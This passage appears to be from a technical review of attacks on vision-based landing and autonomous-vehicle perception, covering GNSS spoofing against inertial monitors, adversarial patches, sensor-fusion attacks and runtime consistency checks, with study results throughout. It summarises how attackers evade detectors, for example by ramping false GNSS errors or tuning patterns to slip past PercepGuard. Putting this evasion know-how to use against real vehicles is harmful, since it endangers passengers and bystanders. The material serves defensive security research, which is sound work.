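The most detailed analysis of an innovation monitor under attack concerns GNSS rather than cameras. In *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues simulated a Boeing 747 descending on a 3-degree path at 63 m/s. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (2017) is a later, longer version of this work.

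The simulated attacker controls every GNSS measurement but cannot alter the inertial readings. The attacker knows the error characteristics of the aircraft's sensors and tracks the aircraft from the ground without delay. The researchers calculated the sequence of false measurements that produces the most altitude error relative to the visible innovation. This applies the steepest-slope idea from protection levels to a whole approach instead of one image. The worst sequence starts with small errors that corrupt the filter's calibration of the inertial unit, which makes later, larger errors harder to detect.

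The monitor had a false-alarm probability of one in a million, and the receiver took two GNSS measurements a second.

| Attacker's tracking of the aircraft | Length of attack | Chance of an undetected altitude error over 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Under 135 s | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Perfect | 140 s | About 6 in a million |
| Perfect | Up to 210 s | Rises towards certainty |
| Random error above 4 mm | All lengths simulated | Below 1 in a billion |

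An attacker has to track the aircraft accurately because wind gusts push it about and the autopilot manoeuvres in response to the false altitude. The inertial unit senses these movements, so the false signal has to include them too. Any tracking error adds noise to the false signal, and the monitor accumulates that noise over hundreds of measurements. Tanıl and colleagues conclude that no existing laser, radar or camera tracker is accurate enough for an attacker to avoid detection.

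The 4 mm figure depends on favourable conditions. The simulation used a high-grade inertial unit and differential GNSS with errors of around a centimetre, treated tracking errors as independent between measurements, and averaged over only 20 samples of them. The researchers also assumed that the monitor was running when the attack began, and warn that their results may be too optimistic if the attack starts before the monitor does. Tanıl's 2016 thesis, *Detecting GNSS Spoofing Attacks Using INS Coupling*, extends the analysis to systems that combine GNSS and inertial data less closely, and finds that the monitors can meet the strictest international integrity requirements for landing.

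This protection does not work against a false runway on the ground. A GNSS spoofer has to know where the aircraft is to imitate the signals it would receive there, but a scene attacker doesn't need to know this because the camera views the false runway from the aircraft's actual position. When a gust moves the aircraft, the false runway moves in the image just as a real one would, and this motion matches the inertial unit's measurements.

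Commercial monitors are much less sensitive than the simulated one. Appendix Q of RTCA DO-384, an industry standard for inertial systems that use GNSS, includes a test procedure for spoofing. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that Honeywell simulated under this procedure at 380 locations in the northern hemisphere. Each simulated aircraft flew straight and level, lost GPS for a few seconds, and then received false signals for 5 to 60 minutes.

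| False motion | Result |
|---|---|
| Position shifts suddenly | Reliable from about 0.3 nautical miles (560 m) |
| Velocity shifts suddenly | Met the 99% target at about 50 m/s |
| False acceleration | 93% success, below the 99% target |

The smallest of these position shifts is about 12 times the width of a 45 m runway. The monitor used a small, low-cost type of inertial sensor and satellite distance measurements much coarser than those in the 747 simulation. The target required the system to detect the attack, keep its position accurate during it, and recover afterwards. These results are useful for protecting an aircraft en route, but they do not show that the unit can detect a 10 m error on approach.

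### Attacks that no detector can distinguish

If an attacker controls enough of the sensors, a better detector may not help. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, an attack can drive a vehicle into danger while remaining almost undetectable, whatever detector the defender uses. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle's dynamics and can falsify both the images and the other sensor readings. If the attacker can also estimate the vehicle's true state accurately, the attack can come arbitrarily close to being undetectable, because all the readings are consistent with the same physically possible flight.

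Vehicles that are unstable without active control are the most exposed, because a small deviation grows exponentially. An airliner displaced from the centreline does not return by itself, but a small error in sideways velocity makes the displacement grow only at a steady rate.

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested the idea on a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone used GPS, an inertial unit and a downward-facing camera to follow a marker on a moving vehicle or land on it. The attacker could read and replace both the images and the sensor data on their way to the controller. The study used two detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One applied a chi-squared test to the filter's innovations, and the other was a neural network trained to recognise unusual behaviour.

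| What the attacker falsified | Deviation | Chi-squared alarm rate | Neural network alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and sensor data | Up to 3 m when following, 1 m when landing | About 1% | About 1% |
| Images only, one task | 0.4 m | 79% | 42% |
| Images only, the other task | 0.4 m | 65% | 64% |

When the attacker falsified everything consistently, alarms were no more frequent than in normal flight. But the attack had to start with a small deviation, because alarm rates rose to between 26% and 79% with the largest one tested.

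The scene, radio and combined attackers described earlier cannot alter an aircraft's inertial readings, so the 2022 proof does not cover them. A scene attack is most like the attack in the images-only tests, in which both detectors worked well. Those tests provide little evidence about a constant offset, however, because the attack began while the drone was already flying by its camera. The drone experiments did not test a combined attack, in which the camera and GNSS data could be false but the inertial readings would be genuine.

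Outside interference can disrupt inertial sensors. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which sound disturbed accelerometers and the gyroscopes of drones. A designer who relies on a small, low-cost unit should test for this instead of assuming that the unit is immune.

### Limits from flight dynamics

Software can also check whether an aircraft could physically make the movement its camera reports. In a level turn, the sideways acceleration is g tan φ, where φ is the bank angle. At 10 degrees of bank this is 1.7 m/s², so an aircraft that starts with no sideways speed needs at least 3.4 seconds to move 10 m. If the camera reports the same movement in one second, the aircraft would have to be banked at about 64 degrees.

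Limits like these catch sudden jumps in the estimate but can miss slower errors. An aircraft descending on a 3-degree path at 70 m/s sinks at 3.7 m/s, and many operators require a go-around if the sink rate exceeds about 5.1 m/s (1,000 feet a minute). If the camera's height estimate drifted at 1.4 m/s, the apparent sink rate would stay within that limit, but the height would be wrong by about 10 m after seven seconds.

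The measured bank angle allows a tighter check. If a false sideways drift of 0.5 m/s builds up within one second, real drift at that rate would have required a bank of about 3 degrees, and the inertial unit can show that the wings stayed level. If the drift builds up over ten seconds, the corresponding bank is only 0.3 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from normal corrections.

A more elaborate check predicts motion from the control commands. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system because the system's motion follows physical laws. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) applied this idea to eleven drones and ground vehicles. The software combined each vehicle's physical properties, its control program and the laws of motion into a model, then compared the model's predictions with what the vehicle did.

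SAVIOR refines this method with a more realistic, nonlinear model of the vehicle and a different way of accumulating errors:

$$C_{k+1} = \max(0,\; C_k + |r_k| - b)$$

Here r is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction, and b is an allowance for normal error. The running total C returns to zero when the differences are small and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. In drone tests, SAVIOR detected nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the 2018 method detected as many only with a false-alarm rate of about 40%.

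Quinonez and colleagues also calculated the worst attacks that would stay just below each method's threshold. A 20-second attack of this kind on the altitude reading crashed the drone under the 2018 method, but under SAVIOR the drone's altitude changed only slightly and recovered when the attack ended. An attacker can still add an error of about b at every step without raising an alarm, so the protection depends on how accurately the model predicts normal flight.

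That is harder for an airliner, whose response changes with its weight, flaps, engine thrust and the wind. Even on the drone, simulated gusts caused false alarms until the researchers added wind measurements to the model. If the crosswind changes by 0.5 m/s, an airliner soon drifts sideways at about that speed without banking, just as the false camera position did in the example above. An airliner can estimate the wind by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, but the ground speed comes from GNSS or the inertial unit, so the estimate is not an independent check on either.

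A healthy inertial unit measures the aircraft's response directly, including the effect of gusts, so a model of the controls adds little when checking the camera. The model is more useful for checking the inertial unit. If the unit reports a steep bank that no control movement or plausible gust could have caused, that is a reason to doubt the reading before using it to check the camera.

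## Checking that successive video frames agree

Software can compare successive images, and what the network finds in them, before it calculates a pose. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats such consistency checks as one family of monitor and uses vision-based landing as its test case. Its examples include checks on the position and shape of a detected box, and on objects that flicker in and out of view. It warns that they are specific to their application and need expert knowledge to design.

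| Check | What it compares | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence and voting | The network's answers over several frames | Brief errors and interference | Errors present in most frames |
| Optical flow | The network's answers on the current image and on an earlier image shifted to match it | Alterations that change from frame to frame | Patterns fixed to the ground |
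| Outline growth | The runway's growth in the image and the closing speed | Errors of scale, such as a taxiway taken for the runway | A false runway of the right size |
| Several networks | Different networks' answers on one image | Patterns tuned to one network | Patterns tuned to all of them, and convincing false runways |
| Overlapping cameras | One scene from two positions | Interference with one camera | Anything on the ground that both cameras see |
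| Learned detectors | New video and the patterns learned in training | Attacks like those in training | Unfamiliar attacks, and attacks designed against the detector |

### Persistence and majority voting

A persistence rule accepts a runway only if the network has found it in enough recent frames. A majority vote accepts whichever answer is more common. If each of n frames is wrong with probability q, the errors are independent and n is odd, the vote is wrong with probability

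$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

| Frames in the vote | Time at 30 frames a second | Vote wrong if 10% of frames are wrong | Vote wrong if 90% of frames are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.10 s | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.17 s | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 0.37 s | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Voting across frames works very well against occasional errors, but if a pattern on the ground deceives the network in most frames, voting makes the deception more reliable.

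The independence assumption is also poor on an approach. An aircraft 1 km out flies about 26 m during 11 frames, so the network sees nearly the same picture 11 times. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging n frames is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 11 frames are worth 1.8 independent frames, and 600 frames (20 seconds) are worth 2.0.

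A vote can also combine the outputs of an attack detector. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, did this with VisionGuard\*. For each frame, the software brightens the image and runs the network again. If the output changes a lot, the frame counts as attacked, and a majority vote over recent frames decides. The paper proves that the vote beats a single frame if the frames are independent, the single-frame accuracy p exceeds 0.5, and the number of frames L satisfies

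$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At 90% accuracy, this requires at least 10 frames. The paper's worked example gives half the value that its formula gives. The bound is conservative, since the exact calculation above shows an improvement with only three frames.

The experiments used videos of road signs, some with stickers that made a network misread them. The videos averaged about 12 seconds, with the camera moving toward the sign from about 15 m away. The table gives the share of frames each detector labelled correctly, averaged over five videos.

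| Detector and sign | Single frame | 30 frames | All earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard\*, attacked stop sign | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| VisionGuard\*, clean stop sign | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93% |
| VisionGuard\*, attacked yield sign | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Detector designed for digital noise, attacked speed-limit sign | 34% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

The detector's errors on the clean stop sign were far from independent across frames. It was wrong on 12.6% of frames. If those errors had been independent, a 30-frame vote would have been wrong less than once in a million, but it was wrong 9.6% of the time. In the last row, the detector was usually wrong on single frames, so voting raised the error rate.

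Voting is more useful against interference that comes and goes. In *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), simulated blur in one frame out of 11, about twice a second, cut a self-driving system's score from 100 to 36. An 11-frame vote would discard isolated bad frames like these. The exact scores mean little, because the test used a single simulated route and, for some other types of interference, attacking fewer frames did more damage.

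Trackers already bridge short gaps by keeping an object for a set number of frames after the detector loses it. In *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020), the attack alarm sounds only when an inconsistency lasts longer than that, which avoids alarms about errors the tracker would handle anyway. However, if the rule requires every frame in the period to be inconsistent, one consistent frame cancels the alarm. A rule that requires only some of the frames to be inconsistent, such as 8 out of 11, is harder to evade. The monitor should also receive the raw detections, because the tracker's smoothed output hides the gaps.

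### Predicting the next image

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each part of an image from one frame to the next. AdvIT, a detector described by Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), uses it in four steps:

1. It estimates the flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. It shifts the earlier frame's pixels along the flow to make a prediction of the current frame.
3. It runs the network on both the prediction and the real frame.
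4. It raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

AdvIT detected more than 95% of attacked frames across several tasks and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. At 0.4 seconds, an airliner on approach flies 29 m before the result arrives. Detection hardly changed when the attacker knew about the check and also tried to fool the network on the predicted frames.

Those attacks added faint noise to the pixels. Object-detection results worsened as the noise grew stronger. Xiao and colleagues measured the chance that AdvIT would rate an attacked frame as more suspicious than a clean one. With one earlier frame, that chance fell from 98% to 84% as the permitted change rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Using five earlier frames raised the 84% to 95%.

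A physical pattern can pass this check because the flow carries it from the earlier frame into the prediction, so the network can make the same mistake on both images. Man, Muller and colleagues make this criticism of AdvIT in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, noting that a patch designed to work in every frame can keep the flow consistent. Networks that estimate flow can also be attacked. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, altering less than 1% of the image disturbed the estimates well beyond the altered area, and in many cases erased the apparent motion of objects.

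An approach offers a way to avoid the flow network. The runway and its surroundings are static and roughly flat, so geometry predicts how each ground point moves between frames:

$$x' \sim K\left(R + \frac{t\,n^{\top}}{h}\right)K^{-1}x$$

Here x and x′ are a point's pixel positions in the two frames, and K describes the camera. R and t are the camera's rotation and movement between the frames, n is the direction perpendicular to the ground, and h is the camera's distance from the ground plane. The symbol ~ means equal up to scale. Software can estimate the whole expression in brackets from four or more background points, such as taxiway markings and road junctions. It can then predict where the runway corners should move and compare this with the network's output.

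Comparing how the detected runway corners and the background move between frames could expose a mark on the camera window, which stays still in the image while the ground moves, or a network error that wanders between frames. Slow drift is hard to detect in adjacent frames. If the network's corner positions start to drift sideways at 0.5 m/s when the aircraft is 1 km out, the error grows by only about 0.015 pixels per frame in the LARD 2.0 image format. After five seconds, the corners are about 3.5 pixels from the positions predicted from the background, which is noticeable if corner errors are normally about one pixel. A designer should therefore compare frames several seconds apart as well as adjacent ones.

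A false runway on the ground or a constant offset still passes this check, as it does the inertial comparison. Hills and buildings do not fit the flat-ground model, so the software would have to exclude them or use a terrain model.

### How fast the runway should grow

A runway of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Its rate of growth gives the time left to reach it:

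$$\frac{w}{\dot{w}} = \frac{d}{v}$$

Here w is the width in pixels, ẇ is its growth per second, and v is the closing speed. The runway's real width cancels out, so this estimate of distance does not depend on the runway record. The following table is for a 45 m runway, the LARD 2.0 image format and a closing speed of 72 m/s.

| Distance | Width in the image | Growth in the next second |
|---|---|---|
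| 6 km | 6.7 pixels | 0.08 pixels |
| 2.5 km | 16 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 1 km | 40 pixels | 3.1 pixels |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 49 pixels |

At 6 km, pixel noise hides the growth, but at 1 km a few seconds of video are enough to detect it. In the earlier taxiway example, the solver placed the aircraft 2 km out when it was 1 km out. A 23 m taxiway would grow from about 20 to 32 pixels in five seconds, but to only 25 if the 2 km estimate were correct. This check is closely related to the comparison with inertial speed in the previous section, but it uses only the outline, so a poor camera angle estimate does not affect it.

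An attack that makes the outline too narrow by a fixed proportion has the same effect as the taxiway, and the check can catch it the same way. An outline that consistently matches a runway 200 m farther along is harder to catch, because it grows at the right rate for that distance. The two distance estimates then agree, although both are wrong.

### Learned expectations of movement

Software cannot calculate exactly how a pedestrian or a car will move on a road, so PercepGuard, a 2023 detector by Man and colleagues, learns how they move. Its recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, classifies an object using only the object's box in successive frames. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the result differs from the main detector's label. Five frames are enough for a decision. The tests used attacks designed to make a vehicle register as a person, and the attacker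 had full knowledge of the networks.

| Test | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of PercepGuard, driving video | Over 99% |
| Attacker aware of it, largest patch | 86% |
| Attacker aware of it, able to alter over half the image | 42% |
| Attacker aware of it, speed data added, simulation | 99% |
| As above, but attacker also falsifies the vehicle's own speed | 85% |
| As above, but attacker also falsifies the lidar (laser ranging) data | 73% |

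The biggest gain came from data the attacker could not alter through the camera. In road tests with altered images displayed or projected on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two at about 2 miles an hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian. The physical patterns also made the detected boxes jump around more than in simulation, which made the attacks easier to detect.

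PercepGuard depends on a conflict between what an object looks like and how it moves, such as when a car is labelled as a person but still moves like a car. A false runway on the ground creates no such conflict.

### Several networks and several cameras

Running two different networks on the same image can expose a pattern tuned to one of them. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this in drones that follow a person by camera. The attacker holds a patterned umbrella that makes the tracking network draw too small a box, so the drone moves closer to compensate. The best patterns had an average success score of about 54% on the network they were designed for, but only 4% on other networks. An earlier version, which included a pattern resembling a standing person, scored 34% and 13% respectively.

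The second result is a concern for runway detection because the more a pattern looks like the real object, the more likely different networks are to accept it. Two networks that disagree about a meaningless pattern may still both accept a convincing false runway. Networks trained on the same images may also make the same ordinary mistakes.

Overlapping cameras help when a problem such as dirt, glare or electrical interference affects only one of them. They can also show that an object is not on the ground. With cameras 2 m apart and the LARD 2.0 format, a point 1 km away shifts by 1.8 pixels between the two images, while lights on a drone 200 m ahead shift by about 9 pixels. Markings on the ground shift by the expected amount whether the runway is real or false.

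AD² learns to check whether images agree across three overlapping cameras and across two successive moments, using a separate part of its network for each comparison. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 simulated driving samples and tested it on 4,450 from a different route. The attacks were blur, which sound can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips, which electromagnetic interference can cause, and faint digital changes that create ghost objects. AD² classified every test sample correctly, taking about 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

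This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same three attacks appeared in training and the attacker did not know about the detector. An older detector with about 20 times as many parameters scored 98.1%, so the task left little room for improvement. A method trained only on clean images could partly tell blurred images from clean ones but could not detect the other two attacks.

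The false-alarm result also covers too few frames for aviation. With no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, even if the samples were independent. That rate would produce about four false alarms over the 2,400 frames of an approach.

### Attacks designed to stay consistent

Xie and colleagues also designed their umbrella patterns to evade consistency checks. They knew the networks and the defences, and added the patterns to recorded video. VOGUES, one of the defences, compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate person detector and checks whether the person's posture changes naturally.

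| Situation | PercepGuard alarm rate | VOGUES alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Plain umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack not designed to evade the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The evasive attack's success score fell by at most about ten percentage points, and against one tracker it rose. PercepGuard almost stopped working. VOGUES still raised many alarms, but it raised even more for a harmless umbrella, so its alarms were weak evidence of an attack.

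A third defence, VisionGuard (unrelated to Kaur and colleagues' detector of the same name), looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. In simulation, it missed the attack at every threshold tried, including thresholds low enough to cause alarms in normal flight. The test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight.

The researchers also attacked three commercial drones, causing captures or crashes, but those tests did not use the patterns designed to evade consistency checks. It is therefore unclear how well those patterns would work under the effects of printing, sunlight and movement, which made the boxes unstable in the PercepGuard road tests.

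A more powerful attacker can change the video itself. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) assumed the attacker had access to a roadside camera's video before it reached the detector. Their software replaced pedestrians with background from earlier frames. On 191 frames from a road junction in South Carolina, it hid every detected pedestrian in 94% of attacked frames for one detector at the lower resolution, and in 71% to 75% for another. Three existing tools for finding altered images had limited success in distinguishing the altered frames from genuine ones.

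The test frames were two seconds apart, and the tools analyzed each frame separately, so the study does not show that the altered video would pass a check between successive frames. The method also needs a nearly fixed viewpoint and an earlier view of the same spot without the object. On an approach, the viewpoint changes constantly, and there is no earlier view of the ground without the runway. The method took 0.07 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for video at 30 frames a second.

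Someone who controls an aircraft's video stream could still, in principle, replace the whole scene with a consistent false one. Such an attacker is outside the scene, radio and combined attacker classes used here. The defence is to protect the connection between the camera and the computer, for example by having the camera sign its images cryptographically.

### What carries over to an approach

There is no known published test of these checks on attacked video from an aircraft's approach. The experiments above involve road signs, cars, pedestrians and small drones, so their detection rates are not estimates for a runway.

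Some attacks should be easier to detect during a landing approach than on a road, though this doesn't apply to a complete false runway. PercepGuard has to accept any movement that a person might make, which leaves an attacker a lot of freedom. A runway's corners can move in the image in only one way for a given camera movement, and software can calculate that movement to within a pixel or so. A pattern that distorts the runway's outline would have to produce the right distortion at every distance during the approach. This is a reason to prefer calculated checks to learned ones where the geometry is known.

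Whether a check is practical may depend on how often it raises false alarms. PercepGuard's false alarm rate of about 5% on normal driving video is far above the limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches discussed earlier. Rain on the window, moving cloud shadows and aircraft crossing the runway could make successive frames disagree. The PASS simulator could help measure how often this happens, but a designer would also need recordings from real approaches in different weather.

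## What attacks on cars that combine cameras and LiDAR show

A camera checked only against its own earlier frames can be consistently wrong, so many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Sweeping the pulses across the scene produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) gives LiDAR's range as over 200 m. An airliner on approach covers 200 m in about three seconds, so automotive LiDAR is of little use for guiding a landing. The car experiments are still relevant because they test whether a second sensor will expose an attacker who has deceived the first, which aircraft checks also assume.

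### Where the software combines the data

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) and *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classify fusion systems by the stage at which the software combines the sensor data. Together, their classifications give five levels. The right-hand column adds the nearest equivalent in a landing system.

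| Level | What the software does | Landing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Adds information from one sensor to the other's input | One network that takes camera and radar data as a single input |
| Learned features | Merges intermediate values from both sensors, then makes one detection | One network with separate visible and infrared branches |
| Cascade | Uses one sensor's detections to decide where to look in the other's data | Using the GNSS position to choose which part of the image to search |
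| Final detections | Runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines the results | Comparing the runway positions found by camera and radar |
| Tracks | Feeds each sensor's results into a filter that runs over time | A Kalman filter that takes positions from the camera and GNSS |

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual security argument for fusion, which is that if an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once, some fusion algorithm could always rely on those that still work. This defense can fail if one object deceives every sensor, or if the algorithm the car actually uses follows a deceived sensor even though another is correct.

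### One object that deceives every sensor

An object's shape affects both its appearance in an image and its LiDAR points. Cao and colleagues therefore made small changes to the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car until neither sensor's network detected them. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the networks. They attacked four pairings of camera and LiDAR networks from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems that combine the networks' final detections by fixed rules.

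The researchers drew each object into 100 recorded road scenes. Both networks missed the altered objects in 91% to 100% of scenes, although they had detected every unaltered one. Objects designed for one pairing worked against the others about 75% of the time. Random changes of a similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so an odd shape alone does not explain the misses.

The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR on a real vehicle detected an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary one in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together only on a model road at about one-seventh scale, where both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time.

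Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, added radar and used a full-size car. Their attacker also knew the networks and could choose the road. Two small objects near a target car affected all three sensors by reflection, so the attacker did not have to transmit anything. The researchers drove towards the target from 30 m to 5 m and counted the frames in which each sensor detected it.

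| Sensor | Detected without the attack | Detected during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one of the three | 100% | 10% |

No sensor detected the target from more than 15 m away. At 5 to 10 m, at least one detected it in 24% of frames, which was too late. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the car collided with the target in both test scenes.

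Zhu and colleagues also tested an older kind of object, designed to hide a car from cameras and LiDAR, on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar. The camera missed the car in 99% of cases and the LiDAR in about half, but the radar detected it every time, so the attack never succeeded. The objects designed for all three sensors succeeded in 94% of cases. An extra sensor therefore helps most when the attacker does not know about it or cannot affect it.

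Changing the networks helped less. Smoothing the inputs cut the success rate of Cao and colleagues' cone from 100% to 66%, and retraining one camera network on altered objects cut the bench's success rate from 100% to 69%. Zhu and colleagues reduced their attack's success rate to 50% by retraining. At least half of the attacks still succeeded in each case, whereas under the budget derived earlier, a landing monitor may miss only about one failure in a thousand.

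### Defeating fusion through one sensor

A network that merges learned features mixes false values from the camera with genuine values from the LiDAR before it detects anything, so it has no separate LiDAR result to fall back on. Cheng and colleagues exploited this with printed patterns that affected only the camera. They tested six networks that fuse raw data or learned features and used each network's internal calculations to design the pattern.

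A pattern attached to a target object worked on all six networks, cutting the average confidence in the object from 0.73 to 0.16. A pattern on the road, meant to hide everything near it, worked on only two. Average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.35 for one and from 0.89 to 0.55 for the other. The other four networks' scores changed by less than 2%. This difference matters for runway detection because an outsider may find it easier to alter the ground near a runway than the runway itself. Before choosing a network, an engineer can measure how strongly it responds to changes in the background.

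For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed a real pattern on a closed road and replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The average detection confidence for three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, so the test did not show what a LiDAR would have measured in the altered scene.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor contributes to a fused result by attacking the sensors one at a time and recording the largest change in the final confidence. The table gives each sensor's share of the total.

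| System | Level | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted box fusion | Final detections | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Learned features | 81% | 19% | Not used |
| CRFNet | Learned features | Not used | 77% | 23% |
| RRPN | Cascade | Not used | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascade | 19% | 72% | 9% |

A system with two sensors may therefore depend almost entirely on one. Nor does a low camera share protect a system from attack. The camera accounts for only 19% in BEVFusion, but both networks that Cheng and colleagues disrupted with a pattern on the road were versions of BEVFusion.

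Sahu and colleagues found similar results in 2026 when they tested two simulated driving systems that turn data from cameras and other sensors directly into steering and braking commands. Their attacker could neither inspect nor query the systems and interfered only with the cameras. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99% even though the other sensors' data were genuine. Their AD² detector checks only the camera images, without using the unaffected sensors.

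Timing is another weakness, because fusion assumes that all the data describe the same moment. An attacker who misaligns the sensors' data in time can cause collisions and needless braking even when the data are genuine. A landing system is also vulnerable to misalignment. The 0.2-second delay considered earlier would put the camera-based position 14 m too far back.

Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the LiDAR, using false laser returns to make a nonexistent car appear. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the car's software. When they placed the false points without regard to the camera, three of the four fusion algorithms tested were generally deceived less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

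The attack became much more effective when the false points agreed with the camera image. A single camera gives the direction of a car but not its distance, so points anywhere along the line of sight to a real car are consistent with the image. The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven algorithms, four of which used fusion. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 m away, at least one of the placements they tried produced a false detection. This result doesn't measure how often a single attempt would succeed.

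Defences designed against false LiDAR points did poorly. Two let through at least 90% of the successful attacks. A third, ShadowCatcher, stopped more of them but also rejected 64% to 97% of genuine objects when used with the fusion algorithms. Tracking did not solve the problem either, as a Kalman filter with an innovation test accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision with a nonexistent car.

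In the physical demonstration, the attacked LiDAR, a 2016 model, and the attacker's equipment both stood still. Guesmi and Shafique list newer units with security features such as randomised pulse timing, which makes it harder to send a false return at the right moment. The networks in all these studies are also several years old, so the success rates do not describe current cars.

### False satellite signals and a fused position

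*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested the kind of fusion most like a landing system's. The system it tested, Apollo, uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS, inertial measurements and a position found by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. The attacker could falsify the GPS position and track the car from a following vehicle, but the other sensors' data were genuine.

Fusion usually limited the damage. Even the most harmful false signals the researchers found moved the car's estimated position by less than 50 cm in 71% of cases. An attacker would have to shift the estimate by more than 90 cm to drive the car off the road, and by about 2.4 m to put it in the oncoming lane. In a few periods, however, the error grew exponentially until the filter began to reject the genuine sources.

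The filter's arithmetic helps to explain this. For one coordinate, the fraction of the innovation that the filter applies, K, and the largest innovation that it accepts, G, are:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} \qquad\qquad G = 1.96\sqrt{P+R}$$

P is the variance of the filter's prediction and R is the variance of the GPS measurement. The factor 1.96 corresponds to a common setting of the chi-squared test. The following example uses an assumed GPS standard deviation of 5 cm.

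| Standard deviation of the prediction | Fraction K | Largest innovation accepted | Largest shift from one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 14% | 11 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 10 cm | 80% | 22 cm | 18 cm |

When the prediction becomes five times less certain, one false measurement can move the estimate 12 times as far. After several such shifts, the genuine LiDAR position differs so much from the estimate that the filter discards it as an outlier.

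An attacker cannot predict when the filter will be uncertain, so the attack starts with small errors and increases them once the filter's estimate begins to shift with them. On six recorded drives, the attack sent the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Each attempt lasted up to two minutes and used the best attack settings for that drive. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates were 84% for leaving the road and 81% for entering the oncoming lane.

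A camera-based check later stopped this attack. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, by Shen, Luo and colleagues, describes LD3, which compares the car's fused position in its lane with the lane lines that the camera detects. LD3 accumulates the differences using the same running-total method as SAVIOR, the drone monitor described earlier.

LD3 detected every attack in 562 recordings and raised no false alarms in normal driving. The average sideways error at detection was under 0.5 m. The method worked because the two positions always agreed to within 0.6 m in normal driving. SAVIOR did little better than chance on the same recordings, probably because its model of the car's motion was too coarse to reveal errors of one or two metres.

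Detecting an attack was not enough to keep the car in its lane. In one set of motorway recordings, more than 75% of attacks still succeeded when the car braked hard but continued to steer by the false position. LD3 instead combines the two positions, giving less weight to the one that is further from the lane centre. With this method, no attack succeeded, and every car stopped within its lane. A small test vehicle also stopped within 0.1 m of the lane centre, but it was moving at only 2 to 4 m/s and the researchers inserted the false positions in software.

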